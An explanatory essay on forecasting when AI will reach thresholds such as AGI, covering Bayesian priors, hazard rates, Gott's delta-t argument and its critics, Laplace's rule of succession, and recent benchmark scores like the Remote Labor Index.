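# How much a few past milestones can tell us about when AI will reach new capabilities

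## Milestones, thresholds and the probability terms needed

Artificial intelligence (AI) has been a field of research since a 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College. AI systems have since passed several milestones, which are dated events in which a machine did something specific for the first time. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of the board game Go, in 2016. The best-known goal not yet reached is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as AGI, whose arrival date people try to forecast.

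What can someone conclude about when AI will reach a target if they know when AI research began, the dates of a few landmarks, and that nobody has reached the target yet? Davidson (2021) considers a simpler version of this question in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. A person goes into isolation in 1956 and receives a yearly update containing only the inputs to AI research, such as researcher-years and computing power, and the fact that AGI does not exist yet. Davidson asks what probability this person should give to AGI by some later year, before considering arguments about which steps remain or how much of the way to AGI the field has come.

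### Three kinds of data

Apart from research inputs, the isolated forecaster has only a starting date, today's date and the fact that the event has not happened yet. Several well-known arguments use only this information. Gott's delta-t argument assumes we are observing a thing at no special moment, and uses its age to bound how much longer it will last. Laplace's rule of succession treats each year without success as a failed trial and computes the chance that the next trial succeeds. Davidson starts from Laplace's rule and adds evidence from comparable technologies.

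A few dated events are more informative, because the gaps between them are evidence of how often such events occur. Estimates of a rate from one, two or three events use this kind of data, as do extrapolations from a list of AI milestones. But the milestones on the list are never the event being forecast. AI victories at chess in 1997 and Go in 2016 are evidence about the date of AGI only if a further assumption links board games to general ability.

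Repeated measurements of a quantity are another kind of data. If researchers give the same test to new AI systems every year, they can see how high the scores are and how fast they are changing long before any system reaches the top of the scale. Trend forecasts depend on these measurements, so they need a test that stays the same from year to year and some reason to think that a particular score corresponds to the threshold in question. Expert surveys draw on all the kinds of data together, since respondents have usually seen all of it and weigh it privately.

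### Prior, likelihood and posterior

A forecaster considers two hypotheses about a laboratory's search for a new catalyst before the search begins. If the problem is easy, the laboratory has a 10% chance of success each year. If it is hard, the chance is 1% a year. The forecaster has no reason to favour either hypothesis, so gives each a probability of 50%. These starting probabilities, called the prior, describe the forecaster's beliefs rather than a physical property of the laboratory. Davidson likewise presents his figures as reasonable degrees of belief instead of objective chances.

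Twenty years pass without a catalyst. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability it gives to what actually happened. Under the easy hypothesis, twenty failures in a row have probability 0.9 multiplied by itself twenty times, or about 12%. Under the hard hypothesis the figure is 0.99 to the twentieth power, about 82%. Bayes' rule combines the two ingredients:

posterior probability of a hypothesis = (prior × likelihood) ÷ (the sum of prior × likelihood over all hypotheses)

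This gives the easy hypothesis a posterior probability, meaning its probability after taking the data into account, of (0.5 × 0.12) ÷ (0.5 × 0.12 + 0.5 × 0.82), or about 13%. The hard hypothesis has the other 87%. The forecaster's estimate of the chance of success in the coming year, averaged over both hypotheses, has dropped from 5.5% to 2.2%.

A second forecaster watches the same laboratory but starts by giving the easy hypothesis a 90% probability. After the same twenty failures, she still gives it 57%, and her estimated chance of success in the coming year is about 6%, nearly three times her colleague's. Both calculations are correct. With so little evidence, much of the answer depends on the prior, and most disputes about forecasts based on AGI not having arrived yet are about which prior to use.

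### Hazard rate and survival probability

The 10% and the 1% in the example are hazard rates, which are the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Under the easy hypothesis, the hazard rate in year twenty is 10%, but at the start the chance that success will come in year twenty is only 1.4%, because the laboratory must first fail in each of the previous nineteen years.

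The survival probability is the chance that the event has still not happened by a given time. (The term comes from the study of lifespans, where the event is a death.) To compute it, multiply together the chances of getting through each year:

S(n) = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ)

where h₁ is the hazard rate in the first year, h₂ in the second, and so on. When the only data are the absence of an event, the likelihood of a hypothesis is simply the survival probability that it implies. The 12% and 82% above are both survival probabilities over twenty years.

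Hazard rates can change over time. If the laboratory works for twenty years at 1% a year and then hires enough chemists to raise the rate to 5%, its chance of still having no catalyst ten years later is 0.82 × 0.60, or about 49%. A forecaster can infer little about those ten years from the first twenty without a catalyst, unless they know how the two periods relate.

A forecaster's hazard rate can also change when the underlying rate is constant. Both original hypotheses had constant rates, but the first forecaster's estimate for the coming year fell from 5.5% to 2.2% because each year of failure shifted her belief toward the hard hypothesis. Anyone unsure of a constant rate will lower their estimate of it as years pass without success, even if nothing about the laboratory has changed.

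### The Poisson process

Some events can happen more than once. A Poisson process is the standard model for them: events arrive at a constant average rate, and independently, so that one event makes the next neither more nor less likely. If the rate is λ (lambda) per year, the probability of exactly k events in t years is

P(k) = e^(−λt) × (λt)^k ÷ k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! means k × (k − 1) × … × 1, with 0! equal to 1.

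If the laboratory makes a major discovery once every ten years on average, λ is 0.1 per year. In any given decade, the chance of no discovery is 37%, of exactly one 37%, of exactly two 18%, and of three or more 8%. A decade with none or several is therefore consistent with the same average. After any discovery, the next comes within a year about 10% of the time and takes more than twenty years about 14% of the time. The process also has no memory, so after fifteen years without a discovery, the expected wait is still another ten years.

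Setting k to zero gives e^(−λt), the survival probability again, but for an event that can occur at any moment instead of once a year. The same model therefore covers both a first arrival and a series of milestones. AI may not fit the model's assumptions, however. Funding and computing power have grown, which is evidence against a constant rate, and a technique that produces one milestone may soon produce several more, which is evidence against independence.

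### What the forecasts are about

All of these calculations require first defining which event counts. AGI in Davidson's sense is one of several targets that have similar names but different conditions. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of machine-learning researchers, asked about "high-level machine intelligence". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a later survey, asked about both that and "full automation of labor", while *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) asked about "human-level machine intelligence".

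| Target | Source of the wording | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| AGI | Davidson | Computer programs do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost |
| High-level machine intelligence | *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers |
| Full automation of labor | *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* | For every occupation, it is possible to build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than people |
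| Human-level machine intelligence | *Forecasting AI Progress* | Machines collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid for them in 2019 |

Davidson's AGI covers only cognitive work, while high-level machine intelligence covers every task. A system that writes perfect legal briefs but cannot direct a robot to fix a pipe is therefore not high-level machine intelligence. That definition also requires machines to be better and cheaper than humans, whereas Davidson's requires them only to be as good and cost no more. The 90% threshold in the 2022 wording allows machines to fail at nearly a tenth of all tasks, and that wording compares them with a median worker.

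Researchers' average answers in the 2024 survey put full automation of labor about seventy years after high-level machine intelligence, even though the first looks like a consequence of the second, since an occupation is made up of tasks. Respondents were told to "Think feasibility, not adoption", so the time businesses would need to adopt the machines does not explain the gap. Either respondents thought an occupation involves more than its tasks, or the wording of the questions changed their answers.

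This kind of confusion also appears in the specialist literature. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), treats AGI as a family of related concepts. It describes high-level machine intelligence in one place as outperforming humans at every task and in another as doing most human professions as well as a typical human, which is much easier to achieve. It also describes full automation of labor as requiring economic deployment, contrary to the survey's instruction. The review's division of targets into three stages helps to prevent such mistakes. A capability first exists, perhaps only inside the company that built it, then organisations put it into wide use, and later it measurably affects productivity, jobs or security. In American manufacturing, the review notes, productivity gains across the sector came two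 to four decades after factories first adopted electricity, though software can spread much faster. A computer scientist who dates the capability and an economist who dates its effect on employment can therefore both be right even if they give very different years.

Even whether "not yet" is true depends on the definition. Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship who writes about AI, defines AGI more narrowly, as an AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks possible on a computer. By that standard, Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI. He asked it to reconstruct a hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941, and it produced work that he thought would have taken people months. The first version was accurate but joyless, a flaw the model did not identify. His definition leaves out physical work,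 dealings with other people and most whole jobs, so his "almost" does not apply to high-level machine intelligence or full automation of labor.

### Fast progress below an unmet threshold

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures this gap between progress and arrival using 240 freelance projects, most of them past work by professionals on the marketplace Upwork, in fields such as architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent, meaning a model that can use software and work through many steps by itself, receives the client's brief and files. Human evaluators compare its output with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good as the professional's and acceptable to a reasonable client.

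In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%, or six projects in 240. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by mid-2026. In November 2026 Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* listed scores of 41.3% for Fable 5.2, 21.3% for Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Some of that rise may come from better working conditions rather than better models. For the mid-2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety, which created the index with the company Scale AI, gave agents a full desktop with more than thirty professional applications, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent to criticise drafts. Scores also depend on the choice of judge. The Center built an automated judge and tuned it to agree with human evaluators on older models, but it then scored OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, while people gave 6.25%.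 Using it in place of the human evaluators would have made progress look much faster than it was. The time horizon, which rates a model by the length of task it can complete, fits the index's results badly because success did not fall as projects got longer.

Even with those reservations, the index captures progress that a yes-or-no record would miss. Its best score rose more than sixteenfold from 2025 to 2026, while Davidson's isolated forecaster would have received the same message in both years, "no AGI yet".

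The score does not measure the remaining distance to AGI either. Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work, projects that require interaction with people, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's rank in search engines. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a report from the research group Epoch AI, points out that the included tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even high scores would not imply the automation of a whole digital profession. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI also tested six current models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for an employee. An agent that completed all 240 freelance projects might still not meet Davidson's threshold, and high-level machine intelligence would also require the physical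 work that the index excludes.

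## Gott's delta-t argument and the prior it depends on

J. Richard Gott, later an astrophysicist at Princeton, visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. Nothing about the Wall's history had determined when he came, so he treated his visit as a random moment in its existence. That gave him a 50% chance of being there during the middle half of its life. If he had come at the start of the middle half, a quarter of the Wall's life was over and 24 years remained. If he had come at the end, three quarters was over and 2⅔ years remained. Gott told a friend there was a 50% chance that the Wall would last another 2⅔ to 24 years, and it came down 20 years later.

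*Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves, 2000) quotes this account, which Gott gave to the science writer Timothy Ferris, and then tries to refute the reasoning. Caves, a physicist, has disagreed with Gott for years over the method, which Gott published in *Nature* in 1993 and called the delta-t argument. The method needs only the age of a thing, so it seems to suit a forecaster who has almost no data.

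### From a random moment to a formula

Gott's argument applies the Copernican principle to time. The principle holds that, without evidence to the contrary, we should assume our position is ordinary. If a person can observe something only while it lasts, and nothing is special about when they observe it, the moment of observation is equally likely to fall anywhere between the thing's beginning and end.

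Let A be the thing's present age, F its future duration and T the total, so that T = A + F. The premises make A ÷ T equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. For any fraction x, therefore,

P(A ≤ xT) = x

If A is at most xT, then T is at least A ÷ x, and the future F is at least (1/x − 1) times A. Writing Y for 1/x − 1, which makes x equal to 1/(1 + Y), gives Gott's rule:

P(F ≥ Y × A) = 1/(1 + Y)

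The chance that a thing will last at least as long again as it already has is 1/2. The chance that its future will be at least three times as long as its past is 1/4, and the chance that it will be at least nine times as long is 1/10. Gott usually prefers a 95% interval, which leaves out 2.5% at each end. The future has a 39/40 chance of exceeding 1/39 of the present age and a 1/40 chance of exceeding 39 times the present age, so it has a 95% chance of falling between the two.

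In *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, Gott (2007) reports several predictions from the formula. Three other scientists used his method to make the one about the British government.

| Thing | Age at the time of the prediction | 95% interval for its future | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative government in Britain | 14 years | 4.3 months to 546 years | Lost power after 3.6 years |
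| The musical *Cats* in New York | 3,885 days | 100 days to 415 years | Closed after 2,663 days |
| Human spaceflight | 32 years | 10 months to 1,248 years | Continues |
| The human species | 200,000 years | 5,100 to 7.8 million years | Continues |

The argument also assumes that the thing will end. In *Gott's Doomsday Argument*, Monton and Roush (2001) object that Gott has no right to assume this about the human race. Gott's answer uses the musical *Cats* as an example. If the show ran forever, nearly everyone who ever saw it would find it almost as old as the universe, so people who saw it in 1993, when it was ten years old, would be in a very special position.

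### The test on New York shows

On 27 May 1993, the day *Nature* published his article, Gott looked up all 44 Broadway and off-Broadway shows listed in *The New Yorker*. He phoned each theatre to ask how long the show had been running, and then recorded when it closed. By 2007, 40 had closed, all within his 95% limits. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) reports that 42 had closed by 2016, still all within the limits.

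Gott ran a larger test on the 313 heads of state and heads of government who were in power on the same day. Assuming no leader stays in office past the age of 100, his intervals were right for 295 of them and wrong for 17, with one case still open. The success rate among the 312 settled cases was 94.55%, almost exactly the expected 95%.

These intervals are very wide, with an upper limit always 1,521 times the lower one. Many people who knew nothing about theatre could have guessed that *Cats* would close between three months and four centuries later. Sober's *An Empirical Critique of Two Versions of the Doomsday Argument* compares the test to checking that a coin is fair by seeing whether 100 tosses give between 1 and 99 heads. Sober argues that Gott's premise implies a whole distribution, and that a serious test would check all of it. In 1969, when the Soviet Union was about 50 years old,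 Gott's rule gave it a one-in-forty chance of lasting more than another 1,950 years. Sober doubts that anything like one in forty repressive regimes of that age last that long.

The success rate was also bound to come out near 95%. Ord imagines estimating every person's remaining life once a year, each time guessing that it equals their present age. The guess is too low during the first half of a life and too high during the second, so half of all the guesses are too low, whether people usually die at 30 or at 80. The 95% interval is likewise wrong only in the first and last fortieth of a life, however long the life is. Gott himself calculates that the interval would be right for 96% of the people alive in 1993, yet nobody believes the method's implication that a person of 60 has an even chance of reaching 120.

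Ord calls such an estimate well calibrated, meaning that it is right as often as it should be across the whole population, but not accurate. The results for the shows and the leaders are evidence that 27 May 1993 was an ordinary day in the theatre and in politics, but not that a show that has run for ten years has an even chance of running for ten more.

### What changes when the forecaster knows the age

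Caves tests the rule on cases where the right answer is already clear. In one, terrorists tell a prisoner that a timer will tick for 30 minutes and then release poison gas. They drug him, and when he wakes, the timer shows that 20 minutes have passed. He has exactly ten minutes left, but Gott's rule gives him a two in three chance of living for at least ten more minutes and an even chance of living for at least 20.

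Now suppose the timer is ticking but has no display. The prisoner knows that the total is 30 minutes but has no idea how much of it has passed, so he can reasonably treat every division of the half hour into past and future as equally likely. Gott's rule then describes his situation correctly, giving him an even chance that more time remains than has passed. But the rule forecasts the remaining time as a multiple of the elapsed time, which he does not know. If he learns it, he can subtract it from 30 minutes and does not need the rule.

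Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, extends this to things whose total duration is uncertain. He imagines a very large collection of copies of the thing. Their starting times are spread evenly over history, which is how he expresses the Copernican principle, and their total durations follow whatever prior the forecaster holds. He plots each copy as a dot, with present age on the horizontal axis and future duration on the vertical axis, and then removes every copy that has not started or has already finished.

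All the copies with the same total duration lie on one diagonal line, since their age and future add up to the same number. They are spread evenly along it, so a fraction 1/(1 + Y) of them have a future at least Y times their age. This fraction is the same on every diagonal, so it holds for the whole graph, regardless of the prior. This is Gott's rule, and Caves accepts that it holds for something in progress whose age is unknown.

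A forecaster who knows the age, however, can consider only the dots on a single vertical line, where every copy is equally old. The number of dots at each height on that line depends entirely on the prior, not on the even spacing along the diagonals.

Suppose a city's theatres put on equal numbers of 10-week and 100-week shows, with openings spread evenly through the year. On any given night, half the shows running are in the first half of their run. A critic who knows the two lengths asks how long one show has been open. If it has been open for four weeks, it is certain to last another four, because even a 10-week show would have six weeks left. If it has been open for 60 weeks, it cannot last another 60, because it will close after 100. Gott's rule gives a 50% chance in both cases. Its errors cancel out over all the shows in the city, so a test on the whole sample does not reveal them.

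If S(t) is the survival probability to age t under the prior, the correct forecast for a thing of known age A is

P(F ≥ Y × A, given A) = S((1 + Y) × A) ÷ S(A)

The forecaster rules out every total duration shorter than the present age and rescales the rest of the prior so that it adds up to 100%. Gott knew the Wall was eight years old, so on Caves's analysis he should have started with his prior beliefs about how long such a barrier would stand and removed the possibilities under eight years.

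Caves uses the journal *Nature*, which was 123 years old in 1993, to show how much depends on the prior. He compares Gott's rule with two other assumptions about the journal's hazard rate. Both use a time scale of 60 years, roughly a human lifetime.

| Assumed hazard rate | Chance of more than 123 further years | Chance of more than 492 further years |
|---|---|---|
| Falls in proportion to age (Gott's rule) | 50% | 20% |
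| Falls with the square root of age | 31% | 3% |
| Constant at 1 in 60 per year | 13% | 0.03% |

The journal has the same age in every row. Caves argues that a forecast should take some account of the lifespans of the people who run and read journals, but he does not claim that his own two models are right. The assumptions matter more over the longer period, since the chance of 123 further years varies by a factor of about four, while the chance of 492 varies by a factor of more than 700.

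### Which prior produces Gott's rule

Gott's 1993 article did not mention a prior, but a critic named Buch supplied one in a letter to *Nature* the following year. His calculation starts with w(T), the prior weight on each total duration T. If something lasts T years and we observe it at a random moment, the likelihood of finding it at any particular age below T is 1/T. Bayes' rule multiplies the two, so the posterior is proportional to w(T) ÷ T for every T above the present age. If w(T) is 1/T, the posterior is proportional to 1/T², and the share of the posterior beyond (1 + Y) times the present age is 1/(1 + Y).

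The prior 1/T comes from the statistician Harold Jeffreys. It gives the range from 1 to 10 years the same weight as the range from 10 to 100, and it keeps its form if the forecaster switches from years to minutes. Gott illustrates it with Jeffreys's puzzle about a traveller in an unfamiliar town who sees a tram numbered 100 and has to estimate how many trams there are, assuming they are numbered from 1 upwards. Jeffreys's prior gives an even chance of 200 or more, and so does the Copernican principle, since a random tram has an even chance of being in the first half.

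Buch meant his derivation as an objection. The weights 1/T add up to infinity over all durations, so they are not a proper probability distribution, which he thought made the rule unreasonable. Gott replied that only the posterior needs to be a proper distribution, and it is. Caves agrees with Gott on this point but finds a different mistake in the calculation.

The theatre example shows the mistake. Suppose the critic learns that a show has been open for eight weeks and wants to know whether it is a 10-week or a 100-week run. Counting gives the correct answer of 50% for each, because equal numbers of short and long runs opened eight weeks ago and all of them are still on. Following Buch, she would start with 50% for each because equal numbers of each kind open, then apply likelihoods of 1/10 and 1/100. She would wrongly conclude that the short run is ten times as probable as the long one,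 which gives it a probability of about 91%.

She went wrong by combining numbers that describe different groups of shows. The likelihoods 1/10 and 1/100 apply to shows running tonight, while the 50% applies to all shows that open. A long run is on stage for ten times as many nights, so long runs outnumber short ones ten to one among the shows running tonight. If she starts from that ratio, it cancels the ratio of the likelihoods and she gets 50%.

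The chance that a thing is in progress at a random moment is proportional to its duration, T. The weight on T for a thing already known to be in progress is therefore T × w(T). Buch and Gott left out this factor of T. Multiplying T × w(T) by the likelihood 1/T gives w(T), with the durations below the present age removed, which agrees with the graph.

Gott's rule requires a posterior proportional to 1/T², so the prior must be proportional to 1/T² too. Under that prior, the probability of lasting beyond T is proportional to 1/T, so the chance of reaching (1 + Y) times the present age is 1/(1 + Y). The hazard rate is 1 divided by the age, which would have been one in eight per year for the eight-year-old Wall and would be one in 80 per year for an 80-year-old wall. With Jeffreys's 1/T prior, the corrected calculation gives no forecast, because the weights on durations beyond any given age still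 add up to infinity.

Caves shows that 1/T² is scale-free too, meaning that someone who knows a thing is in progress would hold the same beliefs after stretching its past and future by the same factor. He concludes that this prior expresses the definite information that the forecaster can identify no time scale for the thing's past or future.

### Six old dogs and two baseball teams

In late 1999 Caves emailed everyone in his department to ask about their dogs. He compiled a list of 24, with names, breeds and dates of birth, and had it notarised. Six of the dogs were over ten years old. Under Gott's rule, each had an even chance of living to twice its age. Caves offered Gott a $1,000 bet on each of the six that it would not, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour. Anyone who believed the rule would have expected to win $3,000 in total, with only an 11% chance of losing money overall.

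Gott turned Caves down, saying "I don't do bets". When Caves contacted the owners in May and June 2008, all six dogs had died. Only eight and a half years had passed, and each dog would have needed more than ten to double its age, so Caves would have won every bet.

Gott answers that the rule applies to a dog picked at random, or to all 24 together, and that the oldest dogs in a sample "are special by definition". He expected his 95% intervals to be right for at least 22 of the 24, and they probably were, for the same reason that they were right for the shows. But in giving this answer he concedes most of what Caves wanted. Gott's published predictions are about single things of known age, and we recognise a 12-year-old dog as special because we know how long dogs live. A visitor who had never heard of dogs could not tell from the number 12 whether the animal was young or old. The bet therefore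 showed that the rule fails when we know the typical lifespan, but it did not test how well the rule works for someone who doesn't know it.

The baseball examples are closer to forecasting a first arrival, because the duration is a period in which something has not happened. In 1996 a reporter asked Gott when the Chicago White Sox, who had last won the World Series in 1917, would win it again. As The New York Times later reported, he said there was a 95% chance that they would fail for the next two years but win before the year 5077, if the team still existed. They won in 2005, and Gott counts the prediction as a success.

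Caves points out that the same rule gave only a 10% chance of a title by 2005. Assuming that each of the 30 major-league clubs is equally likely to win each year gives 26%. In 2008, the Chicago Cubs had gone 99 years without a title. Gott's rule implied a 50% chance that they would wait at least another 99, while the equal-chances assumption gives 3.5%.

The Cubs won in 2016. Gott's rule had given them about an 8% chance of a title by then, and the equal-chance model about 26%. For both teams, the equal-chance model gave the actual outcome roughly three times the probability that Gott's rule did. Two wins are slight evidence, and Caves does not think the equal-chance model is right either, but it uses a fact anyone can look up, the number of clubs. The Cubs' long drought is weak evidence that they are a bad team now, since players, managers and owners all change in much less than 99 years.

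### The case for using the rule anyway

Defenders of Gott reply that no one should use the rule on dogs or baseball. In *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age* (2006), the philosophers Monton and Kierland argued that Caves had read Gott uharitably, as though the rule were meant to override everything else we know. Gott says that better data give better forecasts. He compares three 95% intervals for Bill Clinton, who had been president for 127 days when the *Nature* article appeared. The rule gave him between 3 and 4,953 more days in office. Using the records of earlier presidents narrowed this to between 72 and 4,295, and adding the constitutional limits on a president's term narrowed it to between 226 and 2,796. Clinton stayed in office for another 2,795 days.

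Gott also says his rule does not apply at weddings. A guest who has just heard the vows should not predict that the marriage has an even chance of ending within minutes. Monton and Kierland explain this by a selection effect. The guest came to see the marriage begin, and would have seen it at one minute old whether it was going to last one year or fifty, so its age gives her no evidence about how long it will last. Even someone who came across the couple by accident should not use the rule, because everybody knows something about how long marriages last.

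For a case without such knowledge, Monton and Kierland imagine a visitor to a park full of geysers on another planet who has no idea how long geysers erupt. She reads on signs that one geyser has been erupting for 10 minutes and another for 10 years. They think she should expect the second to continue for longer, and that she would be right to be astonished if it stopped just as she arrived. This intuition is hard to resist, and it implies a prior that favours no particular timescale, because her forecast for the first geyser in minutes would be the same number as her forecast for the second in years.

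Monton and Kierland's direct answer to the missing factor is that Caves has misunderstood what Gott's prior describes. Caves treats 1/T as a belief about all the geysers that ever exist, and corrects it because long eruptions are more likely to be under way when the visitor arrives. Monton and Kierland say that the visitor can just as well hold 1/T as a belief about the geysers erupting now, which already includes the correction. Caves makes the same observation mathematically when he shows that his prior of 1/T² over all things becomes 1/T over things in progress.

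Gott and Caves agree on the algebra, and on the forecast for someone who cannot identify any time scale. Caves writes that in this situation Gott's rule is "your best bet", and he insists that he has refuted its derivations rather than the rule itself. They disagree about how often the situation occurs. Gott says he uses the scale-free prior because he does not know the scale of a thing, not because he thinks it has none. Caves thinks that for most things people care about, especially human institutions, we know enough to rule out a great many scales, even if we cannot put that knowledge into an exact formula.

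Monton and Kierland concede that a forecaster often, "perhaps always", knows more than a thing's present age, and that the mathematical case for the scale-free prior does not usually apply in practice. Even a geyser's lifetime has a known upper limit, because it cannot outlast its sun. They still defend a weaker claim, that for many kinds of thing greater age is a sign of a longer future, though by an amount that depends on the kind. For example, a couple married for decades will probably stay together longer than a couple married for two weeks. Adult humans are an exception, since greater age is a sign of fewer years left.

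Sober would not grant even the weaker claim without data. He regards the assumption that we observe a thing at a random point in its life as an empirical hypothesis, which may be true of some things and false of others. He responds to the suggestion that biologists use Gott's rule for species when they lack data by saying that they should collect the data. Monton and Kierland find this unhelpful to someone who needs a forecast before the data arrive. They are right, but some data were already available for most of the things on Gott's list.

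Gott cares most about applying his rule to the human species, and he justifies this by pointing out that we have no records of how long other intelligent species last. We do have records for mammals. By Gott's own figures, mammal species last two million years on average and go extinct at a constant rate, which would give humans a 95% chance of lasting between 50,000 and 7.4 million more years. He finds it sobering that the upper limit is so close to his own 7.8 million, but the medians are far apart. Gott's rule gives an even chance that humans will be extinct within 200,000 years, while the mammal figures give an even chance of extinction within about 1.4 million. If the extinction rate is constant, a species' age also doesn't affect how much longer it is likely to last. Sober cites work by the biologist Leigh Van Valen that found this pattern in genera and families, though not in individual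 species. Whether to use the mammal figures depends on whether humans, with their technology, are enough like other mammals to belong in the same reference class, and the Copernican principle can't answer that question.

Gott's rule can also be derived, approximately, without the scale-free prior. Ord assumes that the hazard rate is constant but unknown, and that the forecaster starts by considering every rate between zero and some maximum equally likely. Her estimate of the rate falls as the thing survives, as it did for the laboratory without a catalyst. The longer it survives, the closer she comes to giving it an even chance of lasting as long again as it already has, as Gott's rule does. Laplace's rule of succession is the same calculation with separate trials in place of continuous time. Ord's result depends on her treating rates arbitrarily close to zero as possible. If she is certain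 that the true rate is above some minimum, however small, her forecast gradually stops depending on the thing's age.

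## Forecasts from seventy years without general AI

To apply Gott's rule to AI, a forecaster uses the age of the search for AGI to estimate how much longer it will last. If the search began with the Dartmouth workshop in 1956, it is 70 years old at the end of 2026. If the present is a random moment in the search's lifetime, the chance that it lasts at least ten more years is 70 ÷ 80, or 87.5%, and the chance that it ends by the end of 2036 is 12.5%. The median end date is 2096, when the search would be twice its present age, and the 95% interval runs from about 2028 to 4756.

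The interval excludes very little, but 12.5% for the coming decade is a forecast definite enough to bet on. However, it is the probability that the search for AGI will end, and the search could end in failure if funders lost interest, a war destroyed the laboratories, or researchers found good reasons to think the goal impossible. Readers of an internet forum made this point in 2015, after a contributor used Gott's rule to predict when AI would arrive. The chance of AGI itself in the coming decade is therefore lower than 12.5%, unless the research is sure to continue until it succeeds.

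This forecast also depends on an unstated prior over how long such searches last, as Caves's criticism implies. Laplace's rule of succession starts from an explicit prior and gives almost the same answer.

### The sunrise problem

*The Rule of Succession* (Zabell, 1989) traces the standard illustration of Laplace's rule to David Hume, who wrote in 1739 that it would be ridiculous to call tomorrow's sunrise merely probable. Richard Price, who published Thomas Bayes's work on probability in 1764, disagreed. He imagined a person new to the world who watches the sun disappear for the first time. This person has no idea whether it will return, and can become more confident only by seeing it rise again and again.

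Laplace assumes that the sun has the same unknown chance, p, of rising each day, and that before the first sunrise every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The probability of n sunrises in a row is p^n, so after n sunrises the weight on each value of p is proportional to p^n. The chance of one more sunrise is the average of p under those weights:

∫₀¹ p^(n+1) dp ÷ ∫₀¹ p^n dp = (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

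If only some of the trials succeed, the same method gives (successes + 1) ÷ (trials + 2). The result is the same as if the observer had started with two imaginary trials, one a success and one a failure.

Laplace put the beginning of recorded history 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, before his own time, and calculated odds of 1,826,214 to one that the sun would rise the next day. Later writers ridiculed him for this, but Zabell points out that Laplace immediately added that the odds are far higher for someone who understands what makes the sun rise. His figure was for a person who knows only the number of past sunrises.

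For AI, a year without AGI takes the place of a sunrise. After 70 such years, the chance of another is 71/72, so the chance that AGI arrives in 2027 is 1/72, or about 1.4%. For a ten-year forecast, the forecaster multiplies the chances of ten more failures, updating her estimate after each one:

71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81 = 71/81

Each denominator cancels the next numerator. The chance of AGI within ten years is therefore 1 − 71/81, or about 12.3%.

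The philosopher C. D. Broad found the same fraction in 1918 while studying an urn with an unknown mixture of black and white balls. He assumed that every mixture was equally likely. If the first m balls drawn are all black, the chance that all n balls in the urn are black is (m + 1) ÷ (n + 1). For 70 balls drawn from an urn of 80, that is 71/81. When n is much larger than m, the chance is close to zero. Broad's contemporaries saw this as a serious setback for attempts to justify induction by probability, because seeing a modest number of black ravens would never make it likely that all ravens are black.

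Applied to AI, Laplace's rule gives zero probability to AGI never arriving, however many years of failure the forecaster has seen. This is convenient if we know AGI is possible, but the record of failures provides no evidence that it is.

Davidson calculated a 20% chance of AGI by 2036, based on 64 failed years up to the end of 2020. The same rule now gives 12.3% for the same date, mostly because six of the sixteen years he was forecasting have passed. The chance for a single year has also dropped slightly, from 1/66 to 1/72.

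### How long is a trial?

AI research has no natural unit for counting trials, unlike the sunrise, which comes once a day. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) shows why this matters with two imaginary seismologists, Ada and Byron. Their region has had no earthquakes for ten years, and they want to know the chance that the next ten will be quiet too. Ada treats a decade as one trial, so she has seen one quiet trial and gets 2/3. Byron treats each year as a trial and gets 11/21, or about 52%.

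They disagree because they started with different priors. Before looking at any data, Ada gave a quiet decade a probability of 1/2. Byron gave a quiet first year a probability of 1/2, but ten quiet years in a row only 1/11. A prior that treats every yearly value of p as equally likely does not treat every ten-year value as equally likely.

If the seismologists divide the decade into N trials, the answer is (N + 1) ÷ (2N + 1), which approaches 1/2 as N increases. More generally, suppose an event has failed to happen for A years and the forecaster wants the chance that it will not happen for F more. If she divides the first A years into N trials, the next F years contain N × F/A trials, and Laplace's rule gives

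(N + 1) ÷ (N + N × F/A + 1)

As the trials get shorter and N grows without limit, the added 1s become negligible and the result approaches 1 ÷ (1 + F/A). If F is Y times A, this equals 1 ÷ (1 + Y), which is Gott's rule.

Sevilla and Erdil also derive the formula from a simple form of Solomonoff induction, a theory that gives more prior weight to outcomes that shorter computer programs can generate. A program that waits k steps before a success gets a weight of roughly 1/k². This matches the 1/T² prior that Caves found behind Gott's rule.

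The length of a trial barely affects a forecast made after 70 years, but it greatly affects the forecast the same person would have made in 1956. In the table below, the figures for the first ten years with trials of two years, one year and one month are Davidson's.

| Length of a trial | Chance of AGI in the first ten years of trying | Chance in the next ten years, after 70 failed years |
|---|---|---|
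| Ten years | 50% | 11.1% |
| Two years | 83% | 12.2% |
| One year | 91% | 12.3% |
| One month | 99% | 12.5% |
| Approaching zero | Approaching 100% | 12.5% |

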